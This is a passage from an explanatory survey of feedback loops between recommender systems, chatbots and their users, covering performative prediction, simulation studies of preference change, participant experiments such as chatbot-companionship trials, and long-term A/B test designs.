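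Retraining can settle at a point that is far from optimal. Suppose that each unit of promotion in the baking example raised interest by 0.6. Retraining would still converge, this time to θ = 2.5. But the performative risk would be −0.1θ² − θ, which keeps falling as promotion grows, so the company would always gain by promoting harder. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal points lie close together when the population is insensitive and the loss satisfies certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that the two can otherwise be far apart. It also identifies conditions under which the performative risk is bowl-shaped, and gives methods for minimising it directly.

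The optimum can even make less truthful predictions. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Take a coin with a 60% chance of heads that rises by 3 percentage points for every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 64%, and the coin then does land heads about 64% of the time. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 75%, although it produces heads only 67.5% of the time. The exaggeration pays because it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average error by more than the exaggeration adds. If the coin were a person, a company that minimised its prediction error in this way would have a reason to make the person more predictable. (A later section covers penalties on this kind of influence.)

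### Estimating how people react

To find the optimum, the baking company needs to know how much one unit of promotion raises interest. It could measure this by trying two models. Interest is 1 with no promotion (θ = 0) and 1.25 with θ = 1, so each unit of promotion raises interest by 0.25. From that slope, the company can calculate the optimum of 2.

Organic change can make this estimate badly wrong. Suppose a television baking contest temporarily raises everyone's interest by 0.1 while the second model is running. The company measures 1.35, concludes that promotion raises interest by 0.35 per unit, and calculates an optimum of 3.33. Once the contest ends, that model has a loss of −0.56, which is much worse than the −0.89 from naive retraining. Running both models at once on randomly chosen groups would remove this error.

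Measuring too early causes a different error. If only half of the reaction has happened when the company measures it, the slope appears to be 0.125 and the calculated optimum is 1.33. This happens to equal the stable point, so the company would conclude that retraining had already produced the best model.

The original theory leaves out both problems by assuming that the same model always causes the same data, regardless of when the company deploys it or what came before. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new scoring model works. They describe a "stateful" version of the theory, in which the next distribution of data depends on the current one as well as on the model. If interest in baking moved only halfway to its new level before each retraining, the promotion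 would take the values 1, 1.125 and 1.203 instead of 1, 1.25 and 1.3125. It would end at the same stable point but take longer to get there, so a short study would underestimate the change.

Estimating a full reaction rule would be far harder than estimating one slope, because a company would have to deploy many different models and record what each did to its users. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected such a record from real deployments. Their reasons are that the record would cover only the models the company had tried, would be tied to one model design, and could be very expensive or unethical to collect. They also note that although the basic theory allows people to react to a model's exact parameters, people rarely do, because they usually see only its outputs. This may make the problem easier, since a company could measure reactions to a few features of the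 model's behaviour.

When researchers have no records of how people react to a model, they combine real data with invented reactions. Perdomo and colleagues do this in a simulation of credit scoring, using a public dataset that includes borrowers' incomes, credit lines and defaults. A bank trains a model to predict who will default, and applicants then alter some of their details to look safer. Each applicant weighs the benefit of a lower risk score against a penalty that grows with the square of the change. As a result, applicants shift each changeable detail by ε times the weight that the model gives it. Their age and whether they will actually default don't change.

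Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a different invented reaction, in which only rejected applicants change their details, copying some from other applicants picked at random. Both versions begin with plausible borrowers, but the same bank would face different data in each after its first model went into use. We can't tell from the real starting data which reaction is closer to what applicants do.

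### Predictions that prevent what they predict

In the baking example the model strengthens the behaviour it responds to, but a warning can weaken it. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss school districts in the United States that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, so that schools can give them extra help. If the help works, some of the students marked as high-risk graduate, so the predictions that led schools to help them turn out wrong.

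Retraining on the results can then undo the benefit. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year with a certain pattern of test results. With ordinary care 30% of them die, and with intensive monitoring 10% do. A model trained on old records predicts a 30% risk of death. The hospital monitors everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, so all 1,000 patients are monitored and 100 die instead of 300.

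The hospital now retrains the model on that year's records, which show that patients with this pattern have a 10% risk. The new model issues no warnings, the patients get ordinary care, and 300 die. The next retraining brings the warnings back. The hospital keeps alternating between the two models, like the 1s and 0s in Perdomo and colleagues' example, and every other retraining removes warnings that were saving 200 lives a year. A conventional accuracy check would make this mistake more likely, because the first model predicted 300 deaths and only 100 occurred.

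The hospital could avoid this by recording who received monitoring and predicting the risk under ordinary care. In lending, a prediction of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest making the prediction depend on the interest rate. But if every patient with the warning pattern gets monitoring, the hospital's new records contain nobody with that pattern who received ordinary care. This is the failure of positivity described in the previous section. The hospital would then have to rely on its old records, which become less reliable as treatments and patients change.

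### A simulated community of viewers

Recommenders involve many people and items, which makes their feedback loops hard to solve analytically, so researchers simulate them. Chaney and colleagues, whose account of algorithmic confounding appeared earlier, simulated a community of 100 users to find out how repeatedly retraining the recommender affects their choices.

In this model, every user has fixed tastes and every item has fixed attributes. How well they match determines the item's utility, meaning how much the user would get from it. Users know on average 98% of an item's utility before choosing, so the recommender affects them mainly by deciding what they notice. A user multiplies the known utility of each item by a number that shrinks with its position in the list, from 1 at the top to about 0.16 in tenth place, and picks the item with the highest result. A user would therefore choose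 an item worth 0.2 at the top over one worth 0.9 in tenth place.

At each of 100 steps, ten new items appear and every user picks one item that they have not picked before. Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders with two reference systems:

- Popularity shows everyone the items that most people have chosen.
- Content filtering matches the attributes of items to a profile of the user.
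- Social filtering uses the choices of a user's contacts.
- Matrix factorisation infers hidden dimensions of taste from the whole record of who chose what.
- The random system orders items by chance, and the ideal system orders them by their true utility.

They ran each recommender in two ways. In single training, the system collected data for 50 steps, trained once and then ran for 50 more. In repeated training, it collected data for 10 steps and then retrained at every step on all the data so far, including the choices that its own recommendations had influenced.

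Chaney and colleagues measured how alike people's behaviour became by pairing each user with the user the recommender considered most similar. They then calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number either has chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and have four in common, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. Some overlap is desirable because similar people like similar things, so they subtracted the pair's index under the ideal system. If the pair would have shared two of their ten items under that system, the index would be 2/18, or 0.11, and the excess would be 0.14.

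When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference then faded. With repeated training, all four ordinary recommenders made users' behaviour more alike than the ideal system did. This difference grew with the number of training rounds, but utility did not rise correspondingly. When the researchers paired users at random, the popularity recommender produced the most similarity and content filtering the least. Users whose choices had become more like their nearest neighbour's tended to get less utility relative to what the ideal system would have given them.

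Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users' behaviour about equally similar, but matrix factorisation concentrated their choices on fewer items. A company that tracked only how similar its users were would miss this difference.

The simulated users' preferences never change, so the extra similarity is entirely in their behaviour. The simulation shows that behaviour can converge while tastes stay as varied as before, but it gives no evidence that recommenders make people's tastes more alike.

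Some of the difference between single and repeated training could also come from the early data or the catalogue rather than the feedback loop. The system trained once has five times as much early data unaffected by its recommendations, and it recommends only items that existed when it was trained, while the other system's catalogue keeps growing.

### Repeating the simulation

Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation with their own open-source software. They worked from the published description without asking for the original code, and ran each recommender 400 times in each training mode, whereas Chaney and colleagues had averaged ten runs. They reproduced the main pattern, in which users became much more alike under repeated training and the random system differed little from the ideal one, though their curves did not match the originals exactly.

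This is weaker support than an independent replication usually provides. The original paper left several details open, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after being shown once. Lucherini and colleagues tried many versions and kept the one whose results came closest to the original. A reasonable reading of the paper can therefore produce the reported pattern, but the rejected versions might have shown how easily the pattern disappears. The original paper also gave no confidence intervals, so they could not tell whether the remaining differences came from chance or from their implementation.

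They then added creators to the simulation, who make more of whatever users chose in the previous step. Each creator's output narrowed over time under every recommender, including the random one, and it narrowed most under popularity and social filtering. The narrowing under random recommendations must come largely from the rule that creators follow users' choices, because the random recommender ignores those choices. The differences between recommenders are therefore better evidence of the algorithms' effects than the narrowing itself.

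Adding creators also exposed a weakness in the Jaccard index. If two people are each loyal to a different creator, and the creators' videos gradually become alike, what the two people watch converges, but the index stays at zero because they have no videos in common. Lucherini and colleagues had to use other measures. They also surveyed 15 earlier simulations of recommenders, online sharing and opinion change, and found little consistency in what researchers measured. The studies of filter bubbles each defined the term differently, so two simulations can seem to disagree about filter bubbles when they have measured different things.

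### Different hits in every run

A simulation can also be run many times from slightly different starting points to see how much of the outcome is due to chance. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2021) does this with 4,000 simulated users and 200 items. The system starts with responses for only 0.1% of possible user-item pairs. In each round, it recommends one item to each user, records whether the user accepts or rejects it, and retrains on all the responses so far.

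When the system always recommended the item it predicted a user was most likely to accept, the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. Popularity halfway through a run was also a poor guide to what users would have accepted if they had seen everything. Both problems grew when users were more willing to accept any item, whether or not it suited them.

Burghardt and Lerman explain the mechanism with an extreme case in which the system has learned only one dimension of taste. It then ranks the items in the same order for everyone and recommends the same top item to all users. Which item comes first depends on the few responses the system happened to start with. The system keeps collecting data about the items it ranked highest early on, so it is slow to identify better ones.

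Recommending a random item some of the time largely corrected this. Popularity became more consistent between runs and closer to users' real preferences, the model's errors fell much faster, and users accepted more items overall. The last result seems to conflict with Kuaishou's experience that trying unfamiliar ads on live users hurt performance. But Burghardt and Lerman's simulated users never leave, and they all eventually see all 200 items, so a bad recommendation does little harm and what the system learns from it helps in all later rounds. A real user may close the app after a few bad recommendations. In the simulation, the benefit also became very slight when the tendency to accept unsuitable items varied at random between users and items.

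These runs show a danger in studying a single platform. A researcher who sees that an item became a hit in one real history might credit its quality or the algorithm's tendency to favor it, even though the same item might have failed in another run under the same rules.

### The choice of psychology

Chaney and colleagues and Burghardt and Lerman keep preferences fixed. To study influence on preferences, a simulation needs a rule for how they change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, took three effects from psychology and turned each into such a rule:

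- Mere exposure means that people come to like what they see often. After each recommendation, preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the item shown.
- Operant conditioning means that people turn towards what rewards them and away from what disappoints them. Preferences move towards an item that is better than the user has come to expect, and away from one that is worse.
- Hedonic adaptation means that people return to a personal baseline. Preferences move a fixed fraction of the way back to it, whatever the system shows.

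Each effect has some experimental support. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people saw pictures of invented products with different proportions, and each further exposure to a shape raised their liking for it by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03 points. In another experiment, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. But these experiments lasted minutes or days, while the simulations use the rules to project behaviour over hundreds of recommendations.

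The three rules lead to different long-term outcomes. Under mere exposure, a system that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating draws the user towards one item and keeps them there. Under operant conditioning, the same system produces cycles. The user's interest grows until their expectations catch up. A slight disappointment then turns them away, and they lose almost all interest before something else attracts them. Under hedonic adaptation alone, the recommender has no lasting effect.

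The mere exposure rule has the same form as the influence term in the previous section's weekly equation, and hedonic adaptation is a version of organic change. With a weekly strength of 0.2, either mere exposure or hedonic adaptation toward a baseline of 1 would produce that section's rise in the click rate from 0.50 to 0.60 and then 0.68. If the company then switched to a balanced feed, the rate would fall to 0.644 the next week under mere exposure but keep rising, to 0.744, under hedonic adaptation.

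When both effects operate, the outcome depends on their relative strength. Suppose the user's baseline is 0.2 and the feed shows only topic A. If exposure pulls with a strength of 0.1 a week and the baseline with a strength of 0.01, the click rate ends up at about 0.93. If the strengths are swapped, it ends up at about 0.27. Nobody has measured either strength for that feed, so a researcher could honestly report that the feed largely determines what its users click on or that it hardly affects them.

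The mathematical form of a rule can also determine the result. Curmei and colleagues criticise earlier models that predict radicalisation because repeated recommendations in those models make a person's interest in a subject grow without limit, which they consider implausible. Their own three rules keep preferences within bounds. However, they know of no psychological evidence for the cycles that their operant conditioning rule produces, and they suggest that either the rule is wrong or recommenders create a situation that psychologists have not studied. They did not test any of the rules on data from a working recommender.

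They also found that a system can score well on ordinary measures of success by changing people. They designed a recommender that tracks the direction in which a user's preferences are moving and shows only items further in that direction. With fixed preferences, it did worse than a standard recommender. When mere exposure changed preferences, it achieved both higher engagement and more varied viewing, because it led users from one taste to the next. A company that tested the two systems on engagement and diversity would choose the one designed to move its users' preferences. The baking app's optimum had the same problem, but here diversity, the usual check for narrow feeds, would favour the system that causes it.

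### Broader models of people and AI

Some recent models apply the same approach to society as a whole, where the human reaction is even less certain. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, use three linked equations for people's cognitive capacity, the quality of data and the capability of AI models. In their model, relying more on AI weakens people's cognitive capacity, which lowers the quality of the data used to train later AI models. They argue that beyond a critical level of reliance, the system goes into decline.

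That tipping point does not follow from the equations as printed. With the relations that Wu and colleagues use in their simulation, the equations are linear in the three quantities. For any given level of reliance above zero, the system has a single resting point and always returns to it after a disturbance. As reliance grows, the resting point moves smoothly and stays stable, so human capacity can decline steeply but does not cross a threshold. If the growth and decay rates for capacity are both 1 and there is no outside support, capacity settles at 3 when people hand a quarter of their thinking to AI, at 1 when they hand over half, and at 0.33 when they hand over three-quarters. Wu and colleagues say that their model is conceptual and not quantitatively validated. Experiments with people can test its assumption that reliance erodes ability.

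*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a loop that runs through people's decisions about which AI systems to keep, rather than through training data. Systems that share technology can fail together, and people then choose which to restore. If people reliably restore the systems that have helped them, helpful systems can spread even though helping uses up resources. That advantage disappears if people cannot identify helpful systems accurately enough, or if systems can restore themselves. Here too, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad depends on how people are assumed to respond.

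### Checking simulated users against real ones

A simulated user can match a real log and still be wrong about how the feed influences people, as the two explanations for the rising click rate show. A better check is whether the simulation predicts behaviour under a feed it was not fitted to. A researcher could fit several psychological rules to one group's behaviour, then use each rule to predict the behaviour of another group, randomly assigned to a different feed. A week would be enough in the click-rate example, but effects that build up slowly would need a longer test. Researchers would also need to repeat the test on other platforms, because people may react differently to songs, news and advice.

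Simulated users made with language models need the same check. A model prompted to act as a tired parent or a football fan can write a believable response to a recommendation or a chatbot's answer. But that response is evidence about only one moment, and a feedback loop depends on how responses change over months of exposure. A model given only a description of those months has not had the exposure itself. If its training text includes claims that feeds make people extreme, it may reproduce that pattern. To find out whether it predicts real change, researchers would have to compare its responses with those of people randomly assigned to different exposure and followed over time.

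## Laboratory and longitudinal experiments with participants

Experiments can measure how people react to a system, which the simulations in the previous section had to assume. The researcher records what participants do or want at the start, decides what each one will see, and asks about their preferences afterwards. Researchers who rely on a platform's logs can rarely do any of this. The drawback is that participants are paid volunteers in an artificial setting, and they usually take part for between half an hour and a month.

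### From people to a model and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 people to test whether a bias grows as it passes from people to a model and on to other people. In the main experiment, 50 participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each array were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. This rate was highest in the first block of trials (56.72%) and averaged 51.87% in the later blocks.

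The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new arrays, the network answered "more sad" 65.33% of the time. The same network had almost no bias when trained on correct answers, so the amplification came from the human data, and in particular from their noise, since participants were right only 63% of the time. When a model can't predict the answer from the image, it makes the fewest errors by giving the more common answer, so a slight bias in the data can make it give one answer consistently. When the researchers trained the network on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Its bias stayed at 3 percentage points when they instead used the correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad".

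Next, 50 new participants did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more trials in six blocks. On each trial they answered, saw the model's answer and could change their own, which they did in 32.72% of disagreements. The answers they gave before seeing the model's were "more sad" 50.72% of the time in the first block and 61.44% in the last, so participants had learned the model's bias and were not just deferring to it on each trial.

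A chain made up only of people did not show this effect. Another 50 participants studied answers from the original group and then judged new arrays, answering "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original group. A further 50 saw those people's answers and then answered "more sad" 51.45% of the time, compared with 50.6% before seeing them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

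The model might have had more influence because its answers were more biased, or because people trust a computer more on this kind of task. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot misled two more groups of 50 about who their partner was.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 6.4 points | 33% |
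| Model | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | Model | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Both explanations hold. Participants were almost three times as likely to switch to the same human answers when they thought a model had produced them. Their bias also grew, with "more sad" answers rising from 49.0% in the first block to 54.6% in the last, even though no AI was involved. The human chain may therefore have been stable partly because people discount each other's opinions. The model's accuracy hardly justified participants' trust, since it was right 66% of the time, only slightly more often than the people who had trained it.

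Judging sadness in faces is unlike most uses of AI, so Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing such pictures for 1.5 seconds each. They picked the white man 32.36% of the time before and 38.20% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.42% to 27.28%.

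The loop can also help people, as it did in a task where practice with an accurate algorithm improved participants' own estimates of how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. But Glickman and Sharot did not test whether any of these changes last. Participants in the face task saw the model's answers until the end, so their bias may have faded within an hour after they left, much as the original bias faded with practice.

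### The same comics in a different order

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks an option, observes a reward such as a rating, and gradually favours the options that have done well while still trying others. Standard versions assume that the average reward from each option never changes. In a recommender, this means assuming that people's enjoyment of a genre doesn't depend on how much of it they have just seen.

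Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested this assumption with online workers in the United States, 316 of whom finished the study and passed its attention checks. Each participant read 50 comics from five series (family, office, gag, conservative political and liberal political) in under half an hour and rated every comic from 1 to 9. One of four bandit algorithms chose the comics for some participants, while others chose their own.

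To test whether preferences were fixed, the researchers gave two more groups the same 50 comics in different fixed orders. They didn't use a bandit for this test because it shows people different comics depending on their ratings, so a fall in someone's ratings might come from the comics themselves. The first group, of 40 people, rotated through the five series. The second, of 38, read ten comics from one series, then ten from the next. If preferences were fixed, the two groups' average ratings would differ only by chance.

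The rotating group rated the liberal political comics 0.57 points higher, the conservative ones 0.45 points higher and the family ones 0.29 points higher. The researchers considered all three differences significant. But while people who didn't read comics every day preferred the rotation in every series, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, daily readers preferred the blocks of ten, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. For the office comics, these opposite reactions almost cancelled out, leaving an overall difference of 0.05 points.

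This evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The confidence intervals come from resampling the ratings separately at each step, which ignores that people who rate generously at one step tend to do so at the others. Most people's total scores were between 200 and 430 out of 450. With about 40 people in each group, chance could easily produce the overall difference of 0.3 points per comic. Splitting participants into daily and other readers leaves even smaller groups, with as few as 16 people in one of them.

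Even if the differences are real, they may not be lasting changes in taste. Someone tired of political cartoons after the tenth in a row may enjoy them again tomorrow. The result is a problem for algorithms that assume a rating means the same thing at any point in a session, but it is not evidence of user adaptation.

### A month with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, and the final sample was 981 people. Each condition combined one of three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (anything the person liked, a daily personal topic or a daily impersonal one).

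The study measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it from 1 to 5. The differences between conditions were small. Compared with text, the neutral voice lowered final loneliness by 0.04 points and dependence by 0.07, while the engaging voice lowered them by 0.03 and 0.11. Compared with open conversation, personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 points but lowered dependence by 0.06.

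These comparisons also lose some of the benefit of random assignment because they control for daily usage time, which the assigned condition affected. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, controlling for time removes that part of the voice's effect. It also compares people who talked for six minutes because of the voice with people who would have talked that long by text, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

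The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Fang and colleagues describe this as a correlation because they did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, and loneliness could have led people to talk for longer.

Across all conditions, loneliness and contact with others both fell very slightly over the month. The study had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. They first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so the results leave out any change during that week.

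A smaller trial, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did include people who used no AI. It assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Without the word-game group, any continued use of the companion might have been attributed to a special appeal of artificial friendship.

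### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but smokers can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots that act like friends could separate wanting from liking.

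The researchers altered Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding the pattern made the model warmer and more likely to talk about its supposed feelings and express interest in a relationship. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five settings from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unaltered. In simulated conversations, the steering vector kept the model's manner more stable than written instructions did when a user asked the model to change it.

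The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation with a model and 1,820 stayed to the end. Dropout did not differ between conditions, so it is unlikely to explain differences in their results. Participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomised whether they discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

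After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored about 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to about 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the others. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between the two.

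As the main measure of wanting, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" from 0 to 100 each week. Those who used the relationship-seeking versions gave ratings about 6 points higher. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster with friendlier models. At the end, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their answers at the start.

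Kirk and colleagues then found that liking fell while wanting rose in 23% of participants. They estimate that one more person in every 23 (about 4 in 100) would show this pattern if given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so very small changes can count as signs of dependency. Far more participants (45%) came to both like and want the model more.

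The AI's friendliness over the month had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Discussing emotional matters left participants with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than discussing politics. The AI's memory of earlier conversations also made little difference to most outcomes. This fits the five-day Google DeepMind experiment mentioned earlier, in which repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation.

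The falling engagement ratings matter for feedback loops because developers often train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations. A developer who collected ratings only from the first session would measure an advantage for friendliness nearly three times as large as the one that remained after a month. If a model trained on those ratings also made people want more AI companionship, treating their later requests for it as independent demand would be algorithmic confounding.

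### Measuring a change in preference

People are poor judges of whether a system has changed their preferences, even though asking them is the simplest way to find out. In the dot experiment, participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. People also misremember their own ratings. When Liu and colleagues tested participants right after they had read 50 comics, they could tell whether they had seen a given comic at least 90% of the time, but they were right only 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the group, about whether they had rated a comic five or higher. People who misremember what they liked half an hour ago are unlikely to describe accurately how their tastes have changed over a month.

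Kirk and colleagues measured interest in future companionship by asking the same question before and after, which avoids relying on memory. But a repeated question can change meaning even if its wording stays the same. For the first three weeks, the statement about conversations being "finished this week" referred to a weekend's break. In the fourth week, participants were about to lose the model for good, and most of the rise in sadness came then. Some of the apparent growth in attachment may be a reaction to the end of the study.

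Kirk and colleagues also used a behavioural measure. They told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the model on only one day. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, so the month of use may not explain the difference. People also often said goodbye to the coldest version, and overall the relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. People may say goodbye out of attachment, good manners or curiosity about what the model will say.

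The researchers kept each model's settings fixed for the month. This made each model a frozen reference, meaning that a change in how people judged it would reflect a change in the people. (A later section covers shifting standards among people who rate chatbots.) But each participant rated only their own version. If everyone had also talked to one common model at the start and the end, the researchers could have seen whether a month with a friendly chatbot changes what people want from chatbots in general, or only how they feel about the one they used.

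### More time and another round of training

A month may be too short for some effects to appear, but longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) responded, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But participants chose how much they used chatbots, so other differences between heavy and light users may explain the result.

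Dropout on this scale can hide a large effect. Suppose the app harms 500 of 1,000 users, and 100 of the harmed and 271 of the unharmed answer the second survey. The response rate is then 37%, as in the real study, but harm appears to affect 27% of users instead of 50%. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which models who comes back and adjusts the results. Its accuracy depends on assumptions about why people left, which the researchers could not check without data from those people. One advantage of the experiments on live feeds in the next section is that companies can follow their users without persuading them to fill in a survey.

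Most of these experiments also cover only half of the loop. The chatbot trials measured how a model changes people but did not train a new model on what those people then said. Glickman and Sharot trained a model on people's answers and then tested its effect on new people, whose bias rose from 3 points to 11 by the final block. They didn't train a second model on the new answers, so we don't know whether the bias would keep growing. It could not exceed 50 points, when every answer is "more sad", and people might stop trusting the model well before that. The comics bandits did update on each reader's ratings, but the test of changing preferences came from the two groups without a bandit.

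An experiment could cover the whole loop by dividing participants into many separate chains of groups. In half of the chains, the researchers would retrain the model on each group's answers before showing it to the next group. In the other half, they would leave the model unchanged. The difference between the two halves would estimate the effect of retraining. Such an experiment would be expensive because people in the same chain share a model and its chance errors, which makes the chain the unit of statistical analysis rather than the person. Twenty chains of five groups, with 50 people in each group, would need 5,000 participants and still provide only ten chains per condition.

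## Randomised tests of user adaptation on live platforms

Companies can run experiments on groups of millions of their existing users for months or even years. The standard method is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the existing version of a product (A) or a changed one (B). The season, the news and competitors' moves affect both groups, so comparing them removes most of the change that would have happened without B. But the remaining difference combines people's immediate reaction to B with whatever they have learned from using it.

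One test on the Microsoft News homepage replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report in *Novelty and Primacy* that clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button beside it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the gain shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people who were used to reaching their email this way kept pressing the button in confusion, tried its neighbour, and gradually learned that the page had changed. Microsoft stopped the test midway.

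A novelty effect fades as users get used to a change, while a primacy effect grows. A longer test can show that an effect is drifting, but not why. In another Microsoft test, people who opened an updated app saw either a full page about the changes or the regular page with a small notice. In the first three days, the full page reduced views of the regular page by 5.07%. By the third week, the reduction was 1.23% and no longer statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues classify the early drift as user learning. But the full page appeared only the first time someone opened the updated app, so its effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything.

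### Giving both groups the same version

Google's search advertising team wanted to measure "ads blindness", in which people become less willing to click on ads because of the ads they have already seen, and its opposite, "ads sightedness". *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) distinguishes the effect a company observes during a test from the final effect after launch, once users have changed their behaviour in response. A summary of the work, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explains that the learned part of the effect is often much smaller than the immediate part. A slight shift in the immediate effect, caused by the season or another update, can therefore hide the learning. The team found it "basically impossible" to correct for such shifts with statistical models, so they changed the design of the test.

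Google's simplest design adds a post-period after the A/B test, when both groups get version A for a while. Engineers often run such A/A tests to check their equipment, because two random groups that get the same version should behave alike. If the groups differ in the post-period after a long A/B test, the difference must come from what they experienced during that test. Google also runs an A/A test beforehand to check that the groups start out alike.

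In the influence-only example from the section on logs, the two groups had click rates of 0.68 and 0.50 after two weeks on different feeds. If both groups then get the same feed, the gap starts at 0.18 and shrinks by a fifth each week, to 0.144 and then 0.115. If all the change had been organic, there would be no gap. A company can therefore use a post-period that starts promptly to measure how much people changed and how quickly the change wears off. However, it learns nothing about adaptation until the treatment ends, which may take several months.

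### Comparing long-exposed users with fresh ones

Google's other design gives results while the test is still running. It identifies users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser to recognise it on later visits. One group of cookies gets version B every day. A second group also gets B, but Google draws it afresh each day from a large pool of cookies that otherwise get A. On any given day, both groups see B, but only the first has a long history with it. Hohnhold and colleagues call this a cookie-cookie-day comparison.

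Suppose a search engine tests two versions of its results page, and page B shows more ads than page A. In October, people click on an ad in 10 of every 100 searches on page A and 12 of every 100 on page B. By December, people who have had page B all along have become a quarter less likely to click on ads on either page. Christmas shopping also raises everyone's clicks by a fifth. In January the shopping ends and the company gives everyone page A.

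| Ad clicks per 100 searches | October | December | January, page A for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page A throughout | 10.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Page B until the end of December | 12.0 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Page B for one day only | 12.0 | 14.4 | – |

In an ordinary A/B test, page B gets 2 more clicks than page A in October and 1.2 fewer in December. Neither difference measures learning. In December, users with long exposure to page B click 10.8 times and users exposed for one day click 14.4 times, which correctly gives a learned drop of a quarter. The one-day users also make 2.4 more clicks than users on page A, which is the immediate effect of page B in December. The ordinary test's result of −1.2 is this immediate gain of 2.4 minus the learned loss of 3.6. The post-period in January shows the same drop of a quarter, from 10.0 to 7.5 clicks.

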